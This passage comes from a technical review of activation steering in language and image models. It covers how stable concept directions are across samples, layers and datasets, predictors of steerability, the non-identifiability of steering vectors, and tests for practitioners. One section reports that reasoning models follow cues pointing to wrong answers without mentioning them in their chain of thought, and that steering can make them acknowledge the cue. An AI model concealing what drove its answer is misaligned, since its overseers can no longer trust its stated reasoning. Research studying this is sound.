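Braun measured how quickly the vectors stabilise as pairs are added by comparing vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. But Braun drew the small samples from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures. A cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

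Directions for more steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs, as one would expect if their pairs agree. This relationship did not hold across prompt types. When prompts included an instruction but no filled-in answer, 10 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, yet these vectors steered no more reliably than those from other prompt types. The pairs probably agreed so well because the instructions accounted for much of each difference. Agreement can therefore help rank behaviours when the prompt format is fixed, but changing the format can raise agreement without improving steering.

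Another predictor of steerability is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The groups formed distinct clusters for behaviours that steered well and overlapped for the others. Braun also fitted linear classifiers, which separated the groups with little or no overlap even for the less steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence that the groups are separable, because Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

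### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personality and behaviour, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

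SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋))

Here μ is the difference of means, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when the group averages are far apart compared with the variation inside each group.

Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated the ratio for each dataset at each layer and compared it with steerability at that layer. Across all the models the correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Within single models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Average agreement between the pairs predicted steerability nearly as well, while an estimate of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted it poorly. The correlation was still 0.74 after they adjusted for differences between datasets, so the ratio might also help a developer choose a layer.

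The ratio contains the same quantities as the formula for sampling noise. With n unpaired examples in each group, the cosine between the estimated and true differences of means is about

1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

With 100 examples per group, an SNR of 0.01 gives a cosine of 0.71, and an SNR of 0.1 gives 0.95. A low SNR therefore makes the direction hard to estimate, which may be one reason it predicts weak steering.

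Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this idea with artificial activations, each a sum of one known target direction and a few unrelated ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the target direction. The ratio correlated only weakly with the number of unrelated directions active at once (−0.33) and hardly at all with how much the directions overlapped.

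This supports the explanation, but the formula already predicts much of the result. In the artificial data, the unrelated directions appear to vary in the same way in both groups, so sampling noise is the main source of error. The experiment doesn't test whether the ratio can detect a confound. In a dataset with a skewed mix of topics, the topic would push the two averages apart and could raise the ratio while making the direction worse.

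Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that their results are correlations, and that some unknown factor could cause both good separation and good steering. Braun gives the same warning and suggests that this factor could be whether the model represents a behaviour along a coherent line. Testing this would require control over how a model represents a behaviour, which nobody has yet.

The vector's length may also account for part of the correlation. Researchers usually add the steering vector unscaled, so a longer vector gives a steeper slope, and the squared length is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. The share of anti-steerable inputs avoids this problem, because a longer vector makes a slope steeper but doesn't normally change its sign. Braun and colleagues found that agreement between pairs predicts this share too, so length can't be the whole explanation.

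### Layers, related concepts and positions in an image

The studies above look at disagreement between examples in one setting. A concept's direction can also change with the part of the network a researcher examines. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked when a CAV in one layer can have the same effect as a CAV in a later layer. Let f be the computation between the layers. A step v₁ in the earlier layer must then produce the same step v₂ in the later one for every activation a:

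f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

They prove that this holds only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats whenever the activation moves by v₁. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many replace negative numbers with zero. Raising an entry from 2 to 3 then raises the output by 1, but raising an entry from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ matches both changes.

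The mismatch can change the conclusion of a TCAV test. In the image classifier ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones, although the CAVs detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues found complete disagreement, with half of the layers on each side of the neutral score, in only 2.1% of the combinations of concept and class they tested in ResNet-50. In about another 12%, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

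An experiment on related concepts used networks trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept.

In a version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours, the TCAV test suggested that "red" made the network more likely to predict "striped triangle". Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on colour. The CAV for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

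A concept's direction can also depend on where the concept appears in a picture. Nicolson and colleagues computed separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the "stripes on the left" CAV had a clear positive influence, but the "stripes on the right" CAV often had no significant influence. A general "stripes" CAV averages over these positions, much as a steering vector averages over questions.

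The choice of reference examples can also make opposite concepts look alike. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11, while "regular" had a cosine of zero or less with every other concept. The reference photographs for both CAVs showed neither kind of vessel. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the similarity to this shared reference set and doubt that the CAVs represent the intended concepts. But the CAVs may legitimately share a component for the presence of visible vessels. Contrasting regular with irregular vessels directly would cancel that component.

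### Other datasets and other models

Using a different collection of images can change a concept's direction almost completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed CAVs for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "bag", in a scene-recognition network, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

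The two collections contain different scenes and show the concepts at different rates. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. TCAV's usual classifier may also contribute to the instability, since Scherbakov and colleagues' differences of means changed far less when a different model wrote the stories. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the instability came from the classifier.

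Researchers can test whether the same method works in different models, but they can't compare the models' directions entry by entry, because each model has its own activation space. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) did this with up to 36 language models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested vectors meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, on 11 tasks such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital and translating a word.

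The paper covers two kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. A task vector is the model's activation at one layer after reading several examples, and it replaces the activation for a new prompt. The table shows how often each kind recovered a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

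| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The search tried many combinations of layer, strength and number of heads and kept the best result, so even the middle row is optimistic. The best settings also varied widely. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512, whereas the usual recipe assumes that a few heads are enough.

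Da Silva and colleagues could not trace the variation to any particular feature of the models' design. Their result is compatible with that of Tan and colleagues, who found that the same behaviours were easier to steer in two models. Behaviours can rank in the same order in both models even if a method works well in one and poorly in the other.

### Vectors that transfer between cues

A steering vector sometimes still works when the context changes. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor or a hint hidden in the formatting. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them. To make a model acknowledge the cue, the researchers steered it with the difference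 between its average activations in responses that mentioned the cue and in responses that did not.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. It raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor's remark by 26 percentage points on MMLU questions, 10 on BBH (reasoning problems), and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the cued answer about as often as before, so steering did not simply make the cue more persuasive.

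In that model, a vector computed from one cue or set of questions worked about as well on a different cue or set as a vector made for that purpose. The size of the effect depended mainly on where Nguyen and colleagues applied the vector. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the target cue's own vector, but at only 0.11 with the transferred vector's effect on its original cue. Shared measurement noise inflates the 0.87 figure, but the pattern remained when they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions.

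Three of the four cue vectors in Gemma-3 12B were fairly similar, with cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, which may explain some of the transfer. But the vector from the BBH problems transferred well even though it didn't align with the other three. It came from an early layer, where activations can have a different geometry. Each vector's layer was chosen separately, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the layer from that of the dataset.

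### Several vectors in place of one

If a steering vector averages over different directions, a natural remedy is to find them and use them separately. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do this with a small sparse autoencoder in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They match each token's activation from the concept examples with the most similar activation in a batch of reference examples, and take the difference. This should cancel much of what the token itself contributes.

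They then train the autoencoder on the differences instead of on ordinary activations. Its decoder has no constant term, so it rebuilds every difference as a sum of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. A language model compares text written with and without each basis vector and describes the change. Automated checks discard vectors that are irrelevant, duplicate another vector or don't have the described effect.

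Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets and two models, and report that the remaining basis vectors have consistent, distinguishable effects. In a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, the ordinary difference of means contained parts related to refusing requests, and deleting them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is good evidence that one steering vector can combine several effects.

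It is weaker evidence of a solution to anti-steerable inputs. In the example with four kinds of difference, a perfect method would find four directions, but a developer would still need to know which one suits a new input. A detector like the one in FairSteer might choose between them, but it would add another component that can make mistakes. Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn different features when trained with different random seeds, so the basis vectors need their own stability test. A much smaller autoencoder might do better on that test, because it has fewer features to divide the data among.

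### Curved paths

Separate vectors are still straight lines, and some concepts are curved, such as Engels and colleagues' circle of the days of the week. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is well outside the circle, and its angle is about a third of a day back towards Wednesday, even though the same step moves Monday forward a day.

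Averaging the steps from each day to the next over all seven days works even worse, because the steps form a closed loop and average to zero, so the difference of means gives no direction. Rotating the activation by 51 degrees within the plane of the circle moves each day to the next and keeps the activation on the circle.

A curved edit can therefore succeed where every fixed vector fails, if the curve is real and the researcher knows its shape, but for most behaviours nobody knows the shape. The closest test among the methods described earlier is Simai and colleagues' nonlinear decoder, which computes a different shift for each activation. It reduced toxicity barely more than a fixed vector did, so varying the shift helped little for that behaviour.

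Braun describes a trade-off between fixed vectors, which can be estimated from little data but may be unable to make the required change, and more flexible edits, which can make the change but may overfit the examples. Braun concludes that the less steerable behaviours seem to need more flexible edits, but tested only fixed vectors.

### Subspaces

A subspace can represent a concept with several directions without requiring a curve. It can also be easier to estimate than the individual directions inside it, as with Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable autoencoder features.

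One way to steer with a subspace is a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which the concept examples have large activations and shrinks the rest:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

A conceptor scales an activation separately along each main direction of R, the average of hhᵀ over the concept examples' activations h. It multiplies the activation's component along each direction by r/(r + a⁻²), where r is the mean squared component of the examples along that direction and the constant a sets how much to keep. With a = 1, it keeps 90% of the component where r is 9, and 9% where r is 0.1. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, report that conceptors outperformed adding a steering vector on several tasks.

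A basic conceptor uses only the concept examples, so it also keeps directions in which all text has large activations. Xenos and colleagues' CCS method reduces this problem by penalising directions that other concepts share. But CCS uses the subspace only to clean up a single vector, which it then adds to every input, so its success doesn't settle whether one vector is enough.

Subspaces work better for removing a concept than for adding one. Deleting the plane that contains the weekday circle erases the day regardless of which way the days run around the circle, but it also erases anything else stored in that plane. To add a behaviour, the developer has to choose a direction within the subspace, and the right direction may still vary between inputs.

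## Does an unstable direction make an intervention unreliable?

Estimates of a concept direction can differ with the examples, the method and the context. It is tempting to conclude that any intervention that uses such an estimate must be unreliable too. The argument has three premises:

1. An intervention acts along the estimated direction.
2. The estimate changes with the sample or the context.
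3. Different directions have different effects on the model.

If all three hold, the effect of the intervention also changes with the sample or the context.

Addition, removal and the affine edit all act along the estimated direction by definition. How much that estimate changes depends on the data, and directions computed from a few examples can differ widely. More examples reduce sampling noise, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N law, but they don't remove the effect of a change of context. The main dispute is whether different directions have different effects.

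### Directions that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that very different steering vectors can have the same effect. When a researcher adds αv to an activation, the later layers turn that push into a change in the logits. For a small push, the change is approximately

αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0, which are the pushes that later layers ignore. Since J(v + n) = Jv, adding any such n to a steering vector changes its direction but not its effect.

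Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. The steering vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) are 127 degrees apart, but both raise the first number by 1, so they have the same effect on the output. Nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which was the "real" concept direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector non-identifiable for this reason. Testing more prompts would not help if the later layers ignored the same directions on every prompt.

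The argument is correct for small pushes, but its practical importance depends on the size of the null space. A typical language model has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 numbers per activation, so every direction could affect the logits, in which case J would have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs respond appreciably to only a few directions, and estimate 139 such directions among 2,048 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and 57 among 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

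However, these estimates come from activations on 200 prompts, not from J itself. With one activation per prompt, the activations span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 90% of Qwen's space and 95% of Llama's would look unused whatever the later layers did. Also, pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a large effect.

Researchers compute a difference of means from activations, not from the model's outputs, so a null space does not make it unstable. Non-identifiability limits what they can infer when a vector works.

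### The tests by Venkatesh and Kurapath

The latest version of the paper tests Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors from contrasting requests, such as one for a professional email and one for a text to a friend. They compared each vector's effect with that of a vector pointing in a different direction. Some pairs had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects differed little.

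The null-space argument allows such pairs only if most of each vector has no effect. If two vectors of equal length share the part that later layers use and differ only in the part those layers ignore, a cosine of −0.54 means the shared part is at most 23% of each vector's squared length.

A small difference between two steered models could also mean that neither vector did much. The main statistic, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation, so it leaves out the unsteered model. In the first version of the paper, which covered three traits, d averaged 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama (0.2 counts as a small difference). But models steered with only a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector scored 96% to 101% as high as models steered with the steering vector.

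The null-space argument predicts the opposite result, because a vector that later layers ignore should have no effect on its own, not the full effect. The most likely explanation is that the percentages compare raw scores, and that neither kind of vector moved the scores far from their unsteered values. If so, the two kinds of vector look equivalent because both have little effect, which is not evidence that either can steer a model reliably.

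The size of the added vector is also unclear. In the first version, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose it so that the combined vector was about as long as the original. But adding a perpendicular vector always produces a longer vector, so the added vector must have been small unless they rescaled the result. In the latest version, the added vectors have length one, but the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. Adding a vector of length one turns a steering vector of length one by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. This objection doesn't apply to the pairs with negative cosines, because adding a perpendicular vector always turns the original by less than 90 degrees.

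Vectors with similar average scores can also produce different results on individual inputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to produce highly correlated scores, but in the first version of their paper the average correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. Randomness in the generated text probably explains some of the shortfall, so the low correlations don't prove that the vectors worked on different inputs. In the latest version, d also reached about 0.7 in one test setting, which is far from negligible.

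The clearest problem is off-target effects. A perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed Qwen's logits about as much as the steering vector did, so its effect persisted through the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare steering to a steady wind and the perpendicular part to turbulence, which carries similar energy but doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction. If they are right, the perpendicular part changes other parts of the output without changing the trait score, so the vectors would be equivalent only on that score.

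### Stronger evidence for and against

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give better support for the null-space idea in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and split each steering vector into two perpendicular parts. One part lay in a small subspace to which the scores of the answer letters were most sensitive, and the other was the rest. The part in the subspace had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the choice of letter.

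This part has almost the same effect as the full vector, although the angle between them is about 67 degrees (the cosine is the square root of 0.154, or 0.39). Most of the steering vector could therefore change without changing this result. Gao and colleagues measured only one effect, though, and the rest of the vector may do other things.

The best evidence that direction matters comes from *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which compared a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy with 960 other directions in Qwen3-14B. It scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, which gives a fairer comparison than making all the vectors the same length.

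Luo and colleagues tested three groups of 320 directions. The first group was random, and the second was random within the eight-dimensional subspace where activations varied most. For the third, they took the differences between paired examples, flipped the sign of each difference at random and averaged them. The table shows each group's effect on the model's preference for the intended answer, in logits. The steering vector had an average effect of 4.23.

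| Directions | Typical size of cosine with the steering vector | Effect that 5% of directions exceeded | Directions that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the subspace | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Differences with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

Among the directions with random signs, those with a higher cosine with the steering vector generally had a larger effect (rank correlation 0.94). All four directions that worked better than the steering vector had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it. Direction therefore matters, but a vector 36 degrees from the original can work slightly better.

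The correlation doesn't show how much a small error in the direction weakens the steering effect, because it covers everything from nearly identical directions to nearly opposite ones. The results also come from one behaviour and one layer of one model. Some random directions had more than half the effect of the steering vector despite being almost perpendicular to it. Matching the off-target change probably let Luo and colleagues apply many of these random directions at a much higher strength.

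Tests of a different steering method also suggest that the answer varies by model. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane defined by the concept direction and a second direction. Replacing the second direction with a random one weakened or distorted control over refusals in most of the six models tested, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control. When both directions were random, five of the six models hardly responded.

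These results are compatible with the null-space argument. A small part of a steering vector can produce most of its effect, so a change in that part alters the effect much more than an equally large change elsewhere. The cosine between two estimates doesn't show which part changed.

### When a change of direction matters

Sampling noise can make directions unstable without making their effects erratic. In the idealised case with 50 concept examples and 1,000 reference examples, two independent estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.54. Each had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the true direction, and the rest of each estimate was noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

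Suppose the model reads the concept along a direction close to the true one. The random noise in each estimate is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it typically changes the reading by only about 0.68/√4,096, or 0.01, per unit of steering strength. Either estimate, scaled to length one, would produce about 73% of the full effect, give or take a percentage point. The two estimates would steer the concept almost equally well even though they point in different directions. In this case, instability only weakens the effect, and a developer can offset that by increasing the steering strength.

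Real sampling noise is more harmful than noise spread evenly across all directions, because activations vary more along some directions than others. If those directions encode a text's topic or length, the later layers are likely to use them. Two estimates that differ along such directions may have different effects even if their cosine similarity is high.

The effect also depends on which words a direction promotes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 concepts and found that steering worked when a direction, passed through the model's output layer, promoted the target word. Directions that promoted unrelated words had unpredictable effects. If a new estimate shifts a direction towards promoting unrelated words, steering with it would become less reliable. A shift that leaves the promoted words the same may do no harm.

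Errors in the estimated direction harm removal much more than addition. In the idealised case, removal would fail in the same way each time, because every estimate would leave most of the group difference in place.

The null-space argument doesn't show that removal is reliable either, because removal uses the direction twice, once to measure the activation and once to change it. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two numbers, and a researcher estimates the concept direction as (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0). Adding the estimate at 1.41 times the intended strength produces exactly the intended effect. But removing the estimate from the activation (2, 6) gives (−2, 2) instead of the correct (0, 6). The second number, which previously had no effect on the output, now affects it by changing the first.

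*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar problem in patching, which copies the component along a direction from one input's activation to another's. The paper adds a direction that later layers ignore to a "dormant" direction, which can affect the output but along which the two activations hardly differ. Patching along either direction alone does nothing, but patching along their sum can change the output because the variation along the ignored direction activates the dormant one.

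Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers dispute how often this explains published results. They examine the related question of why patching a learned direction often changes a model's output more than patching the whole activation. In one sentiment test, a learned direction scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to select such a part, whether or not it represents the concept more cleanly. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess over that effect disappeared.

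These findings matter most for claims about what a vector means. Someone who steers a model towards honesty may not care that a very different vector would work equally well. But successful steering, however large its effect, does not show that the vector is the model's representation of honesty.

### A stable direction can still fail

An intervention can also fail when the direction is perfectly repeatable. For example, Gao and colleagues built steering vectors using NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed each vector from questions in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters.

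With the original letters, steering raised the preference for the intended answer by 4.63 on average. Under the five other letter assignments, the push towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In these questions, the vector mainly represented answer letters. Drawing new examples would not have exposed the problem, because they would all have used the same letters.

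The problem isn't universal, since on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed meaning more than letters. A developer who tested only the original letters could not tell whether the vectors were mainly following meaning or letters.

A stable direction may also work for only some inputs. Braun's vectors, for example, could converge without steering reliably. Even in the test by Luo and colleagues, where the average effect was 4.23, at least seven of the 128 inputs moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

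A stable direction therefore does not guarantee a reliable intervention. The evidence also does not show that steering strictly requires stability, since two estimates of a direction can differ in ways that hardly affect the model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks's successful transfer from synthetic scenarios to real résumés suggests that an edit can still work after a large change of context.

### The missing experiment

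No published study appears to vary stability alone and measure the resulting bias or behaviour. Several come close:

- Anderson and colleagues turned a steering vector by chosen angles and found a cone of directions that still worked. This varied how far the vector was from the original, not how well repeated estimates agreed with each other.
- Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples for a "vegan" persona in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from larger datasets worked better and tolerated higher strengths. Bas and Novak credit stability, but extra examples usually make a vector more accurate as well.
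- *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two sets of examples for a method that combines sparse autoencoder features. The resulting vectors had average cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, and the behavioural effects were nearly the same. Two samples with such similar vectors say little about what happens when estimates disagree.
- *Steering Under Compression* (2026) drew five fresh sets of examples and computed new vectors from each. It separates variation between runs from noise in the test questions, which the missing experiment would also need to do. But its purpose was to compare compressed models with full-precision ones, and it drew new test questions at the same time as new examples.

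A suitable experiment could compare two groups of directions that are equally accurate but differ in stability. Researchers would first estimate a reference race direction from a very large sample, then build 20 directions for each group, each with a cosine of 0.8 with the reference. In one group, the directions would share almost the same error, so their cosines with each other would be close to 1. In the other, the errors would be independent, so these cosines would be about 0.64.

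The researchers would then apply every direction to the same résumés, using both removal and the affine edit. For each direction, they would measure the race gap, the overall interview rate and the number of decisions that moved the wrong way. If the results varied more across the group with independent errors than across repeated runs of a single direction, instability would have made the edit unreliable.

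The errors would have to come from real resampled examples, because evenly spread noise is unusually harmless. The experiment would also have to be repeated with several different shared errors, since any one might be unusually helpful or harmful. An easier first step would be to compute Karvonen and Marks's race direction from 20 random subsets of their scenarios and report how much the hiring gap varies.

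### A test for practitioners

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to test each direction directly. The first two steps below need only stored activations, so developers can use them to detect a poor direction before running the edited model.

1. Resample both the concept examples and the reference examples, using halves that don't overlap, and compare the resulting directions. A low cosine means that there are too few examples or too much noise. Removal needs a stricter standard than addition.

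2. Measure how well the individual examples agree with the direction. If the halves agree but the examples don't, the direction is a precise average of different effects, and more data will not help. For unpaired examples, Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio serves a similar purpose. Comparisons should use the same prompt format.

3. Compare the direction with random ones. This detects an effect that comes from disturbing the model and not from the concept. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several vectors meant to improve the detection of pneumonia did not clearly differ from 20 random vectors. Random directions aren't neutral, either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one changed the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, although the learned direction shifted it by another 18 to 34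 points relative to that. Controls built by flipping the signs of paired differences can still contain much of the concept, so a developer should also report their cosines with the original direction. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of these cosines were above 0.5.

4. Try new contexts without recomputing the direction. Changing the answer letters, the prompt template or the writer can expose a confound that every original example shares. A debiasing edit also needs a test on the kind of documents it will meet in use, such as full résumés with real job descriptions.

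5. Count reversed inputs. For each input, compare the result with and without the edit and record whether it moved the intended way. This detects failures that a good average hides. When the model writes free text, some results will reverse by chance, so the developer should also compare repeated runs of the unedited model.

6. Check off-target effects, including behaviours closely related to the target. The test prompts must give those behaviours an opportunity to appear, as Ong and colleagues point out. A check for unsafe advice, for instance, needs prompts that might elicit it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) used eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma-2 models and found that the side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The ranking of steering methods also changed from one measure to another, so a developer should look at each measure separately. No steering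 method in that comparison offered a better trade-off overall than simply asking for the concept in the prompt, which makes a prompt a useful baseline for this step.
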